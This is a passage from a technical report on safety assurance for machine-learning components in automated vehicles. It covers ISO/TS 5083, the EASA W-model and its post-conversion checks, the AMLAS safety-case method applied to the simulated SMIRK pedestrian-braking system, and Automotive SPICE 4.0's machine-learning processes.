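The appendix does not list the tests to repeat after retraining. For transfer learning, in which developers start from a network trained for another task, it requires the team to document the reuse and put the new network through the same validation and testing, because the reuse could harm safety. The same rule would be a sensible minimum for any retrained network.

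### From the white paper to ISO

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and cybersecurity for automated driving systems* (ISO/TR 4804, 2020) has a 12-page Annex B with the same title as the white paper's appendix. The annex is informative, meaning that it contains no requirements. In the main text, ISO lists validating subsystems based on machine learning as one of five key challenges in testing cars at Levels 3 and 4.

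ISO withdrew the report in May 2025 and replaced it with a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025). Its main clauses contain objectives and requirements and cover topics such as field monitoring and change management during operation. The annex on learned components is still Annex B and still informative, but it has grown to 17 pages and is now titled "Safety for artificial intelligence (AI) – Application to automated driving systems". ISO lists further material on AI safety among the main changes, so the four steps of 2019 may not have carried over unchanged.

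ISO/TS 5083 exempts systems that were already in operation or under development when it was published, so it will affect cars only gradually. ISO marked it for revision in December 2025, seven months after publication.

### The nine steps of the W-model

EASA and Daedalean worked on their lifecycle from July 2019 to March 2020, using a network that guides an aircraft to a runway as their test case. When their report came out, EASA described the W-shaped cycle as a key enabler for certifying machine learning in safety-critical applications. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, set out its nine steps in a follow-up report:

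1. Requirements management: engineers derive the requirements on the ML component from those on the system, using ordinary development methods.
2. Data management: the team collects, labels and processes datasets that match the requirements.
3. Learning process management: before any training, the team chooses the measures of performance, the candidate designs, the rule for picking a winner, and the hardware and software for training.
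4. Model training: the team trains the candidates and compares them on internal test data until one is left.
5. Learning process verification: the team evaluates that one model on verification data and studies its failures, which feed into the safety assessment.
6. Model implementation: the team converts the model so that it can run on the target computer, the one in the aircraft or car.
7. Inference model verification and integration: the team checks the converted model, including its accuracy, its speed and its use of memory. Inference means running a trained network on new input.
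8. Independent data and learning verification: the team checks that it used the data correctly throughout and that the data is as complete and representative as the requirements demand.
9. Requirements verification: engineers check the component against the requirements from the first step.

The W-model's diagram forms two Vs side by side, going down from the requirements to training, up to the check of the trained model, down again to the conversion, and back up to the requirements. As in the V-model, the last steps pair with the first ones, the requirements check with the requirements step and the data check with the data step. The data check must come after the other checks, because only then can anyone confirm that no verification images leaked into training and that nobody used them to adjust the converted model.

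Cima and colleagues also correct the 2020 report's wording, which they call somewhat misleading because it could suggest that the cycle of training and comparing models uses the verification data. That cycle happens entirely within step 4. A team that evaluates several models on verification data must control this carefully, or it will repeat the mistake of choosing the version that scored best by chance out of fifty and trusting its score.

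### Checking the model again after conversion

The network has to run on a different computer from the one that trained it. Developers train it on powerful graphics processors, where flexibility matters more than speed. The target computer must produce its answer in time and on limited power. Cima and colleagues estimate that finding objects in 12-megapixel images six times a second takes roughly ten trillion operations per second. Developers often compress the network to fit the target computer, by pruning it (removing weights that contribute little) or quantising it (replacing 32-bit numbers with less precise 8-bit ones).

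A common way to quantise a number *x* is

Q(x) = round(x/s) − z, with s = (β − α)/(2ⁿ − 1)

where α and β are the lowest and highest values to be represented, *n* is the number of bits, *s* is the size of one step, and *z* shifts the result into the range of the 8-bit integers. The team can fix α and β in advance by running a sample of images through the network and recording the values that occur.

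A team might compress a pedestrian detector to run on a car's chip. In most sample images, the outputs of one layer lie between 0 and 5.1, and dividing that range into 255 steps makes each step 0.02 wide. A pedestrian in dark clothes at night produces a weak response of 0.04, or two steps, so it is preserved. But a few sample images show headlights shining straight into the camera, and they raise the maximum to 25.5. Each step is then 0.1 wide, and the response of 0.04 rounds to zero. If this happens in enough places, the detector misses people it detected before compression.

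In this made-up case, the team tests both versions on the same 11,000 pedestrians:

| Condition | Found before conversion | Found after conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Day (10,000 pedestrians) | 9,500 (95%) | 9,490 (94.9%) |
| Night (1,000 pedestrians) | 880 (88%) | 800 (80%) |
| All | 10,380 (94.4%) | 10,290 (93.5%) |

Conversion makes the network faster and lowers the overall rate by less than one percentage point, but at night the detector now misses 20% of pedestrians instead of 12%. The trained model met the 85% night target that Kuwajima and colleagues set in their example, but the converted model does not. A team that tested only the trained model would have released the detector without finding this failure.

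This also shows why it matters how the team compares the two versions. Cima and colleagues list several conditions, from strict to loose. The strictest is that both versions give the same output for every possible input. This is usually not achievable, partly because adding the same numbers in a different order can change the rounding. A looser condition is that the outputs never differ by more than a small amount ε. The loosest is that they agree on average over the inputs expected in operation. If the conversion changed only the 90 answers in the example, the versions would agree on 99.2% of the pedestrians, so a rule requiring 99% agreement would pass the damaged detector.

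Average accuracy can be a poor warning sign in real experiments too. Cima and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues, who pruned about 30% of the operations from two image classifiers without raising the average error. On one of them, the error fell slightly, from 6.75% to 6.60%. Results like these support compression, but the averages could still hide a loss of accuracy like the one at night.

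Errors can also arise without compression, because the two computers may order an image's colour channels or handle its edges differently. The network then receives or computes something that did not occur in training. Radlak and colleagues' back-to-back test would detect many of these errors by comparing the two versions' outputs. In EASA and Daedalean's step, the team also measures the converted model against the true answers and checks that it runs fast enough.

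Cima and colleagues suggest relying mainly on measurements made on the target computer for anything that a team cannot prove about the conversion. This reduces how much the team has to prove about its training software, which can be very large. TensorFlow, a widely used training program, had more than 9,500 C++ files in April 2021. However, the target computer processes large datasets slowly. At six images a second, a million images would take one computer about 46 hours, which seems acceptable for a car maker with several test units.

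They also recommend using step 4, not a later step, for any compression that needs extra training. In quantisation-aware training, for example, developers simulate the rounding while the network learns, so the network can adapt to it. Much of the damage then shows up before conversion, when retraining still takes little effort.

Wood and colleagues place compression in the Develop and Evaluate step. They warn that the choice of method has a considerable effect on robustness and recommend tracking the safety measures throughout. But they let a team run its recorded-data tests in software, on the target hardware, or both. The W-model is stricter on this point because it makes the check on the target hardware a separate step.

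### The automotive W-model of 2017

Before EASA's report, Lami, Falcini and Mitidieri had proposed a W-model for cars in *Deep Learning in Automotive Software*, published in *IEEE Software* in 2017. Lami and Falcini worked at Italy's National Research Council and Mitidieri at Fiat Chrysler. They argue that training is a form of programming, which they call "programming by example", so the data should be engineered with as much discipline as the code.

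The 2017 W-model combines the usual V for software with a V for data, which covers the design and creation of the datasets and their use in training and testing. EASA's two Vs instead separate the work before conversion from the work after it. In the 2017 model, the software work has five steps: identify the requirements, develop the learning algorithm, train the network, validate the training and validate the network. None of these steps covers converting the network, so a team that followed the model could miss the loss of night-time pedestrians in the example above.

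The W-model is also less detailed. Training continues until the accuracy reaches its target, but Lami and colleagues do not discuss how to set that target, how to decide what the datasets must contain, or what to do after the car is on the road. They list traceability between the stages as an open problem and leave the detailed description of the model to a working group of the Italian automotive software network. Falcini and Lami suggest developing the W-model further by overlaying it on Automotive SPICE 3.0, the industry's standard for assessing software processes, and say the same might work for ISO 26262.

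### EASA's later revisions

EASA has kept the shape of its W-model and changed the details. In April 2021 it opened a first guidance document for consultation and renamed two steps. "Inference model verification" became "inference model verification and integration", and "data verification" became "independent data and learning verification". The new names clarify that the converted model must also work within the rest of the system, and that the late check covers the learning as well as the images.

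The second project with Daedalean, from July 2020 to May 2021, used a network that spots other aircraft in camera images. The project covered the steps after training in more detail than the first, which had treated them only briefly. In January 2024, EASA published a previously confidential appendix on whether graphics processors can meet aviation's rules for electronic hardware. Meeting these rules is a practical obstacle to the conversion step, because manufacturers keep much of the processors' design secret.

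According to EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, the agency has updated the W-shaped process along with successive versions of its guidance. The MLEAP project used the process as its reference and looked for methods and tools to meet the requirements at each step. EASA's need for such a project suggests that the nine steps leave much unspecified. For instance, they specify when a team should verify its data, but not which method would show that the data is representative.

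### How much data is enough

Neither lifecycle specifies how much data is enough. Wood and colleagues ask for sufficient coverage and name coverage, relevance and a division into groups of similar examples as the minimum measures of quality, but they give no value for any of these measures.

Cima and colleagues come closer, because they use mathematical bounds on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. In the classical bound, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most

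√((d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N)

where *N* is the number of training examples and *d* measures how complicated a pattern the network can fit. For common networks, *d* grows roughly with W·L·log W, where *W* is the number of weights and *L* the number of layers. With a million weights, ten layers and the unknown constant set to 1, *d* is about 140 million. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points would then take about 100 billion labelled images. Lami and colleagues put the datasets of car companies at hundreds of thousands to millions.

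The bound holds, but it is far too pessimistic to use for planning. Cima and colleagues mention other approaches, including bounds based on compression, which may need less data because a compressed model is simpler. They also accept guarantees based on testing, which is more practical because the number of test examples needed does not depend on the size of the network. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 18,000 independent examples are enough to estimate an error rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence.

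Even this figure is harder to meet than it looks. It applies to each condition separately, so a team that wants the same precision for rainy nights needs 18,000 pedestrians on rainy nights. The examples must also be independent, so fifty video frames of one person crossing the road do not count as fifty examples. The calculation covers only verification data and does not help a team decide how many images to collect for training.

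### An aviation process in a car

EASA and Daedalean designed the W-model for aircraft, and some of their assumptions don't suit cars. They assume the network stays frozen in operation, and in their example its output eventually reaches a pilot. EASA's first guidance covered only AI that assists a human. The network in a Level 3 car has to meet the same demands with less human help.

The more serious problem is updating. Aircraft systems usually change less often than car software, and the nine steps end when the engineers have verified the requirements. Cima and colleagues cover monitors that recognise unfamiliar inputs in flight, but no step is included for adding those inputs to the data. If a car maker added images of wheelchair users and retrained its detector, it would have to repeat at least seven steps, all but the requirements and the learning plan. No step is included for checking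 which earlier results still hold. Repeating the steps may be bearable once every few years, but a company that releases new software every month would need to automate most of the work.

This is a reason to adapt the W-model rather than avoid it. The check after conversion is at least as useful in a car, because each update requires a new conversion, which could damage the network. A car maker could also use the white paper's monitoring step to start the next pass through the W. Even with the two combined, the team would still have to work out which tests it can safely skip.

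### Who has taken them up

The white paper has the stronger industry backing. The eleven companies behind it include several of the largest car makers and suppliers, and the ISO documents brought its subject into international standards work. *ISO/TS 5083 Has Landed*, from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, reports that the company led the UK delegation in the working group on ISO/TS 5083. However, none of this shows that a company has developed a particular detector through the four steps.

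There is less evidence from the car industry for the W-models. Fiat Chrysler had a co-author on the 2017 paper and later contributed to the white paper. *How is artificial intelligence (AI) for self-driving cars developed?*, from the car-software supplier Elektrobit, makes much the same case as Lami and colleagues for a more controlled, V-model view of deep learning. In places it matches their article almost phrase for phrase, so their reasoning has reached at least one supplier.

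The practical trials of EASA's version have been in aviation. Cima and colleagues report that others have tried it successfully in further aviation applications. According to Daedalean, a joint project with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) flight-tested Daedalean's landing system and evaluated whether the W-shaped process could satisfy the FAA, which published a report in 2022. For cars, Rabe and colleagues' mapping of the nine steps is research rather than production use.

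## AMLAS and the SMIRK pedestrian-braking example

The white paper and the W-model leave a team with many datasets, reports and test results, but an assessor still has to judge whether these show that the detector is safe. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, proposes a way to make that reasoning explicit. Its six stages run alongside the development of an ML component. Each ends with a written argument for why its evidence is good enough, and together these arguments form a safety case for the component. A Swedish project later applied all six stages to SMIRK, a simulated pedestrian emergency-braking system, and published the whole safety case, including figures that weaken it.

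### How a safety case is drawn

A safety case needs an argument as well as evidence. A finding that a detector recognises 95% of pedestrians is useful evidence only if someone can explain why 95% is enough for this car and why the test images resemble the roads it will drive on. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed article on AMLAS, reports that engineers in aerospace, rail, defence and nuclear power already use safety cases.

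AMLAS uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a standard set of shapes and arrows, to diagram its arguments. A reader starts at the top claim and follows the arrows down to the evidence at the end of each branch.

| Element | Shape | Example from SMIRK |
|---|---|---|
| Goal (a claim) | Rectangle | The pedestrian recogniser meets its safety requirements |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue about development and deployment separately |
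| Context | Rounded rectangle | The ODD |
| Assumption or justification | Oval marked A or J | The hazard analysis gave the recogniser the right requirements |
| Solution (evidence) | Circle | Test results on the verification data |

A small diamond under a claim means that the claim still needs support. Similar components need similar arguments, so for each stage AMLAS supplies a pattern, a diagram with blanks for the team to fill in. Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can be dangerous.

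### The six stages

| Stage | Inputs | Activities | What the argument claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | System safety requirements; descriptions of the environment, system and ML component | Decide which safety requirements the component must meet | The component meets them in the stated environment |
| 2. ML safety requirements | The component's safety requirements | Translate them into measurable requirements on the model; check the translation by expert review or simulation | The translation is valid and the model meets the result |
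| 3. Data management | ML safety requirements | Write and justify data requirements; produce and check three datasets | The data are sufficient |
| 4. Model learning | ML safety requirements, development data, internal test data | Train and test candidate models, choose one, log the decisions | The model passed its internal tests and the team developed it appropriately |
| 5. Model verification | ML safety requirements, verification data, the model | Test the model independently, prove properties of it mathematically, or both | The model meets each requirement on inputs that its developers did not use |
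| 6. Model deployment | System safety requirements and descriptions, the model, operational scenarios | Integrate the model, predict its errors, test the whole system | The requirements still hold in the finished system and during operation |

The first two stages connect the detector to the car's hazards. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing from 50 metres away. The first stage does not specify the technology, so the team can take account of a supervising driver or a backup sensor, either of which reduces what the detector must achieve. The second stage makes the requirement measurable, for instance by requiring the detector to recognise people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, whatever their pose. The requirements should also reflect how dangerous each error is. Reading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is much worse than reading it as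 30 mph, although both count as one mistake in a simple accuracy score.

The acceptable level of risk comes from outside AMLAS, for example from a standard, the performance of an existing system or experts. AMLAS therefore sets no thresholds, and its stages are the same at every ASIL.

The data requirements come from the ML safety requirements and cover four properties. The data should be relevant (taken from camera positions like the car's), complete (covering the conditions in the ODD), accurate (labelled by a clear rule, even for half-hidden people) and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues illustrate imbalance with a model for detecting kidney failure whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%). Completeness quickly becomes unmanageable, since 43 kinds of road sign, seven types of weather, seven times of day and eight degrees of occlusion give 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. The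 data will usually have gaps, and AMLAS requires the team to look for them systematically and explain why they are acceptable.

In the last stage, the team predicts how the model will go wrong and designs the rest of the system to tolerate those errors. For example, the car can decide whether a pedestrian is present by majority vote over several consecutive images. If the detector is right in 80% of images and its errors are independent, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. But consecutive images are nearly identical, so errors tend to occur in several images in a row and the real gain is smaller.

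### How the stage arguments join

The claims from the different stages fit together like this:

- The component meets its safety requirements in the stated environment (stage 1).
  - The trained model meets them (stage 2).
    - The ML safety requirements are a valid translation of them.
    - The model meets each ML safety requirement, as independent tests or proofs show (stage 5).
  - The requirements still hold after deployment (stage 6).
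    - They hold in the integration tests.
    - They continue to hold during operation, because the system detects the model's errors and responds safely.

The arguments from stages 3 and 4 attach to the side of this structure at points that GSN marks with small black squares. Good data and careful training are reasons to trust a model that has passed its tests, but they cannot show that the model meets a requirement. The top claim also depends on an explicit assumption that the system engineers gave the component the right requirements. The safety case for the whole car has to justify that assumption.

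A stage is finished when the team has filled in its pattern and attached the evidence. If the team finds problems at any stage, it may have to return to an earlier one. After retraining, the team must repeat the deployment stage for the updated component, but AMLAS does not list which other evidence is no longer valid. The diagram makes this easier to work out. A new model undermines the internal, verification and integration test results, but the scoping argument and the ML safety requirements normally still hold.

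### Why developers must not see the verification data

In AMLAS, the model meets the verification data only after its developers consider it fit for release, and the developers never see that data.

The main reason is that a training algorithm can fit a model to almost any individual example. Suppose the verification data contain 20 people under open umbrellas and the detector misses 15 of them. If the developers get these images and train on them, the next version will probably find all 20. It may still miss most other people with umbrellas, but the verification result no longer shows the problem.

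Developers need examples from which a model can learn normal driving, while the verification team needs realistic cases that might make it fail. Hawkins and colleagues suggest rare combinations, such as a car using its high beams in fog on a rainy day, with ice on the road and another vehicle approaching on the wrong side. Like the evenly spread dataset in Safety First, a collection of such cases can't show the error rate on the road. Estimating that rate requires a separate, representative sample.

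Repeated attempts can weaken the evidence even if nobody leaks an image. Take a limit of 7% missed pedestrians and a detector that really misses 8%. On 1,000 verification pedestrians, it has about a 13% chance of passing by luck. If the developers submit ten retrained versions that are no better, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.13)¹⁰ ≈ 0.75

In practice, results on the same 1,000 people would be correlated, which lowers the figure, but a team that keeps resubmitting still needs fresh verification data. AMLAS has no rule for when to replace the old data. It requires the team to log how it kept the data separate, and the degree of independence required depends on how critical the model is. For a critical model, separate datasets may not be enough, and the verification engineers may have to belong to another team or organisation.

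### SMIRK and its requirements

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) reports on a two-year project by the research institute RISE and four Swedish engineering companies. Borg and colleagues believe it was the first complete use of AMLAS by people other than its inventors. The code, data and safety case are public. SMIRK runs on a simulated Audi A4 in the commercial simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC, and the project warns against ever using it in a real car.

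The ODD is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural asphalt road with clear lane markings, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, SMIRK runs a pedestrian detector on the camera image. If the detector finds a person and two further checks pass, the car brakes with full force. At 70 km/h, a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, just under the 80-metre range that most of the requirements specify.

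The team's hazard analysis identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. Or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This could also be fatal, for example if another car is close behind, and the driver can do almost nothing about it. The ML component therefore has to identify pedestrians whenever the radar reports an imminent collision, and to reject input that does not resemble its training data. Six performance requirements make this measurable:

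- The component recognises at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres.
- It misses at most 7% within 50 metres.
- It produces false positives in at most 0.1% of images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres at most once.
- It locates pedestrians to within 50 cm.
- It processes at least ten images a second.

The component must also meet four robustness requirements, under which it must work throughout the ODD, whatever the pedestrian's pose, size and appearance. The pose requirement covers only upright people, so SMIRK is not designed to detect someone sitting or lying on the road.

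The 93% threshold comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked that it worked for SMIRK in a feasibility study and later in system tests. But this is a weak basis for a safety threshold, and it shows how little help AMLAS gives with choosing one.

### Data from a simulator

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 data requirements under AMLAS's four headings and traced them to the ML safety requirements in a table. The data had to include pedestrians 10 to 100 metres away, at every angle from which the camera could see them and at speeds up to 15 km/h. A labelled box could be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole person.

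The team generated all the images by script. The simulator's catalogue had eight suitable human figures: three men and three women in casual or business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. Each figure appeared in 616 scenarios that varied in direction, speed and distance. Another 100 scenarios used five basic shapes, such as cones and cylinders, to provoke ghost braking. The collection takes up about 185 GB.

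Half of the figures are adult men, 37.5% are women and 12.5% are children. These shares roughly follow Swedish statistics on pedestrians killed in collisions, 57% of whom are men, but the team raised the share of women to avoid a gender bias.

The team split the data by figure, so no person or shape appears in two sets:

| Set | Human figures | Shapes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development data | Casual man, business man, business-casual woman | Cylinder | Not comparable; its validation part alone has 27,843 |
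| Internal test data | Casual woman, business-casual man | Sphere, cone | 139,526 |
| Verification data | Business woman, boy, construction worker | Cube, pyramid | 208,884 |

This split is much stricter than a random one, which would put near-copies of the same person into every set. Engineers from Semcon led the model's development, with support from RISE. Engineers from a different company, Infotiv, led the verification and took no part in the development.

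### The detector and the check on unfamiliar input

The pedestrian detector is YOLOv5s, an open-source neural network with about 7.5 million weights that finds objects in a single pass over an image. The team trained it from scratch on the development data, then set the confidence threshold at 0.448, which gave a false-positive rate of 0.1% on the validation part of that data.

To decide whether a detection is correct, the team compared the predicted box with the labelled one, using the intersection over union (IoU):

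IoU = area where the boxes overlap / total area that they cover together

A detection counts as correct if its IoU with the labelled box is at least 0.5. A box drawn around a person can therefore count as a false positive if it is much too small or too large, even though braking would be the right response. The team found this so confusing that it recommends internal training for any project that evaluates object detectors.

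After the detector reports a pedestrian, an autoencoder checks whether the image resembles the training data. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reconstruct it. It does this well for the kind of image it learned from and badly for others. SMIRK rejects a detection if the mean squared difference between the original and the reconstruction exceeds 0.004:

(1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² > 0.004

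Here xᵢ and x′ᵢ are the original and reconstructed pixel values, and *n* is the number of pixels. Using the whole image didn't work because the background obscured the differences between a person and a cone. The team instead cut out the detected box and stretched it to a standard shape. The check was still unreliable at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away. A last set of rules applies common-sense constraints, such as that pedestrians stay on the ground.

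### What the results show

The independent tests gave these results on the verification data. The first three rows are shares of all images at that distance, including the few without a pedestrian.

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians recognised within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
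| False positives within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm. The detector alone produces too many false positives, about half of them pyramids, but the check brings the rate well below the limit. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements.

SMIRK with the check does not meet the last written requirement in the table, which allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences. It had them in 2.3%, within the 3% limit used in the test report. The published case does not explain why the limit changed.

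A bigger problem is that each subgroup in the verification data contains only one pedestrian figure, so the results for men cover only the construction worker.

| Figure | Images | Missed by detector alone | Missed with check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 67,609 | 54 (0.08%) | 2,600 (3.8%) |
| Woman in business clothes | 67,569 | 74 (0.11%) | 87 (0.13%) |
| Boy | 67,534 | 4,126 (6.1%) | 4,329 (6.4%) |

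The team calls the children the most troublesome group, but nearly all of SMIRK's failures to detect the boy occur when he is more than 80 metres away, outside the range that the requirements cover. Within 80 metres, SMIRK missed him in only 294 images. The check wrongly rejected 2,762 pedestrian images, all with the pedestrian within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them showed the construction worker. All figures went through the same scenarios, so he appears within 50 metres in roughly 29,000 images. The check makes SMIRK miss him in almost 9% of these, above the 7% limit for pedestrians as a whole.

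The check probably worked as designed. It was trained on two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and a man dressed for roadworks looks different. Rejecting him is especially serious because once the check rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as an anomaly from then on. One bad image early in the encounter could stop the car from braking for him at all, leaving the driver to do it. That may be tolerable at Level 1, where the driver is in charge, but not in a car that drives itself.

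The system tests did not reveal the problem. The team selected 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle, enough to cover every pair of values. The construction worker was in four of them. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK also ignored the basic shapes in all 13 ghost-braking scenarios. A test that runs each combination once can easily miss a fault that affects a few images in a hundred.

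### What a case built on simulated data can prove

Simulated data suit a demonstration like SMIRK because the simulator supplies the labels, anyone can repeat the tests, and nobody is at risk when a simulated child runs in front of the car. The case shows that a team outside York can complete all six stages and produce a result detailed enough for a reader to find mistakes in it. It also supports a narrow claim about how SMIRK behaves in this simulator.

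The SMIRK example cannot support a claim about a real road, for reasons that Borg and colleagues mostly acknowledge. The simulated scenes contain only what the scripts put there, and the background barely changes apart from drifting clouds. The detector has therefore never had to tell a person from a postbox or a tree stump. All human figures return the same radar signal, and the basic shapes share another, simpler one. In an earlier study, members of the team found that nearly identical scenarios could give considerably different results in two simulators.

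The number of images is also misleading, because all 67,609 images of a construction worker show the same man in the same clothes. They cover many distances and angles but almost no variation among people. AMLAS requires a team that tests in simulation to show that the simulator represents the real operating environment. SMIRK avoids this requirement only because the simulator is its operating environment. Borg and colleagues expect SMIRK's requirements to carry over to a real car, and the data and deployment stages to change the most.

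The SMIRK project also found that AMLAS combined well with ISO 21448, which supplied a view of the whole system, and that both were still useful after informal prototyping. Choosing the metric for selecting the best model was a safety decision, because the metric determines which errors matter most. Industry partners were so worried about liability that the project removed most traces of who had contributed what, which is awkward for a safety case. Finding somewhere to store the data also took long negotiations.

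### Criticism, use elsewhere and AMLAS-RL

The most direct criticism of AMLAS comes from Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), researchers at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve. In *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, they argue that the evidence AMLAS requires is complex and expensive to produce, and that the process is largely conceptual and manual, with few supporting tools. They also object that AMLAS concentrates on development and does not fully deal with systems that keep learning or adapting in use. They are promoting an alternative, Assurance 2.0, but SMIRK supports their first complaint, since Borg and colleagues found that its safety case was large even with one pedestrian, one road and perfect weather.

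Chen and colleagues make a more fundamental criticism of GSN. A diagram shows an argument's structure but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough, and some teams draw it after the decisions have been made. Assurance 2.0 requires teams to write down possible objections, called defeaters, and either answer them or accept them as remaining risks. For SMIRK, one defeater would be that the check rejects real people who look unlike the training figures. The team would then have had to look for the problem with the construction worker, and the evidence for it was already in the team's own tables.

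AMLAS also covers one component at a time. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge this limit and tell teams to use it with system-level standards. A car with ten learned components would need ten safety cases and an argument about how the components' errors combine. A safety case for a complete driving service, such as Waymo's, has to cover much more than the models. Borg and colleagues leave open how SMIRK's safety case would change if SMIRK shared a car with other assistance systems.

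AMLAS has nevertheless spread beyond its first example. Paterson and colleagues, who demonstrate the stages on a traffic-sign detector, report applications in healthcare, automotive and aerospace and say that the method has supported guidance for defence, healthcare and car makers. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026), which covers vision-language-action models that turn camera images and language into driving commands, lists AMLAS among recent methods for assuring ML systems. AMLAS is a poor fit for such models because Paterson and colleagues designed it mainly for conventional neural networks and not for large language models.

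*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends AMLAS to reinforcement learning, which uses rewards instead of labelled examples. It keeps the six stages but replaces the three datasets with plans for training, internal testing and verification, because the system generates its own data as it acts, often in a simulator. The four data properties still apply. For example, the simulator has to reproduce real physics accurately, and the training has to explore enough situations. As in the original, the developers do not see the verification plan.

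The example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle in at most 10% of missions.

| Test | Reached destination | Average steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' internal test, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
| Verification, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
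| Verification, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the random trials but failed two requirements when the verification team deliberately started it next to the obstacle. The team would then return to the data stage and revise its plans.

The example supports the case for independent verification, although its statistical evidence is weak. With 250 trials, chance alone moves the success rate by about three percentage points either way, so 57.6% is compatible with a true rate of 60%. The 60.2% in the internal test is equally weak evidence of a pass. The requirement also limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission, but the test results give only an average. A vehicle that averages 15.9 steps may exceed 20 on many missions and still pass.

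Imrie and colleagues also describe a safety case for a learned controller on the Quanser QCar, a physical test vehicle. The safety case draws on both AMLAS and SMIRK, but its developers used only three of the stages and applied them after the controller was finished.

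## Automotive SPICE 4.0 and its machine-learning processes

A team can complete an AMLAS safety case only once the component exists, but a carmaker that orders a pedestrian detector has to judge the supplier much earlier, when there may be nothing to test. Carmakers increasingly judge suppliers with Automotive SPICE, a model for rating how well a company carries out its development processes. It was first formally released in 2005, and version 4.0, released in November 2023, added processes for machine learning.

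### What the ratings measure

The German Association of the Automotive Industry (VDA) publishes Automotive SPICE and a handbook for its assessors. In VDA's *Automotive SPICE Process Assessment / Reference Model* (2023), each process has a purpose, a list of outcomes and a set of base practices, activities that normally lead to those outcomes. Assessors interview the engineers, examine samples of their work and rate each process separately.

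The ratings measure process capability, not the safety of the product. VDA's *Automotive SPICE Guidelines* (2026), the March 2026 draft of a new handbook, defines process capability as the ability of a process to meet current or projected business goals. A supplier can follow an exemplary training process and still deliver a detector that misses too many pedestrians at night, because the requirements were too weak and Automotive SPICE sets no limit on missed pedestrians.

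Automotive SPICE 4.0 describes what each process has to achieve, and the supplier chooses the methods and the order of the work, so the model is not strictly a lifecycle. Assessors then have to determine which of the supplier's activities correspond to which process.

### The five machine-learning processes

Four of the new processes form a group called Machine Learning Engineering (MLE). Data management belongs to the supporting processes (SUP), alongside quality assurance and change management.

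| Process | Purpose | Main practices | Main work products |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE.1 Machine Learning Requirements Analysis | Refine the software requirements that concern ML into ML requirements | Specify requirements on the model and the data; check that they are correct, feasible and testable | ML requirements, analysis results |
| MLE.2 Machine Learning Architecture | Design an architecture that supports training and deployment | Design the model and the processing around it; set ranges for the training settings and limits on computing resources | ML architecture, initial training settings |
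| MLE.3 Machine Learning Training | Optimise the model to meet the ML requirements | Plan the training; select training and validation data; train and tune the model | Training plan, dataset, trained model |
| MLE.4 Machine Learning Model Testing | Ensure that the trained and deployed models meet the ML requirements | Plan the tests; select test data; test the trained model; convert it and test it again | Test plan, test data, test results, deployed model |
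| SUP.11 Machine Learning Data Management | Align the data with the data requirements, maintain their quality and make them available | Set up a data system and quality criteria; collect, label and check the data | Data management system, quality plan, data |

All five processes also include a practice for informing the people affected, and each MLE process has another for keeping its work products consistent and traceable.

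In MLE.1, the team uses the software requirements and software architecture to specify which characteristics the data must have, such as weather, street conditions and people's gender, and in what proportions. SUP.11 then provides a pool of data that meets these requirements, and the team selects separate training and test sets from it. According to VDA, a company may collect and label data continuously for several projects, in which case an assessor considers only the data management that the assessed project needs.

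MLE.4 has much in common with the W-model. The test plan specifies scenarios, such as a sunny day on a gravel road, how often each should occur in the test data, and the expected answer for each image. The team tests the model before and after converting it for the car's computer, so it may notice if conversion made a detector worse at night. However, VDA allows different test data for the two versions, and using different data makes it harder to tell whether a lower score comes from the conversion or from the images.

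Training and testing end when they meet exit criteria that the team has set. VDA requires these criteria but gives no values for them. An assessor can therefore check that a supplier set a target of 85% at night and reached it, but the assessment model provides no basis for deciding whether 85% is enough.

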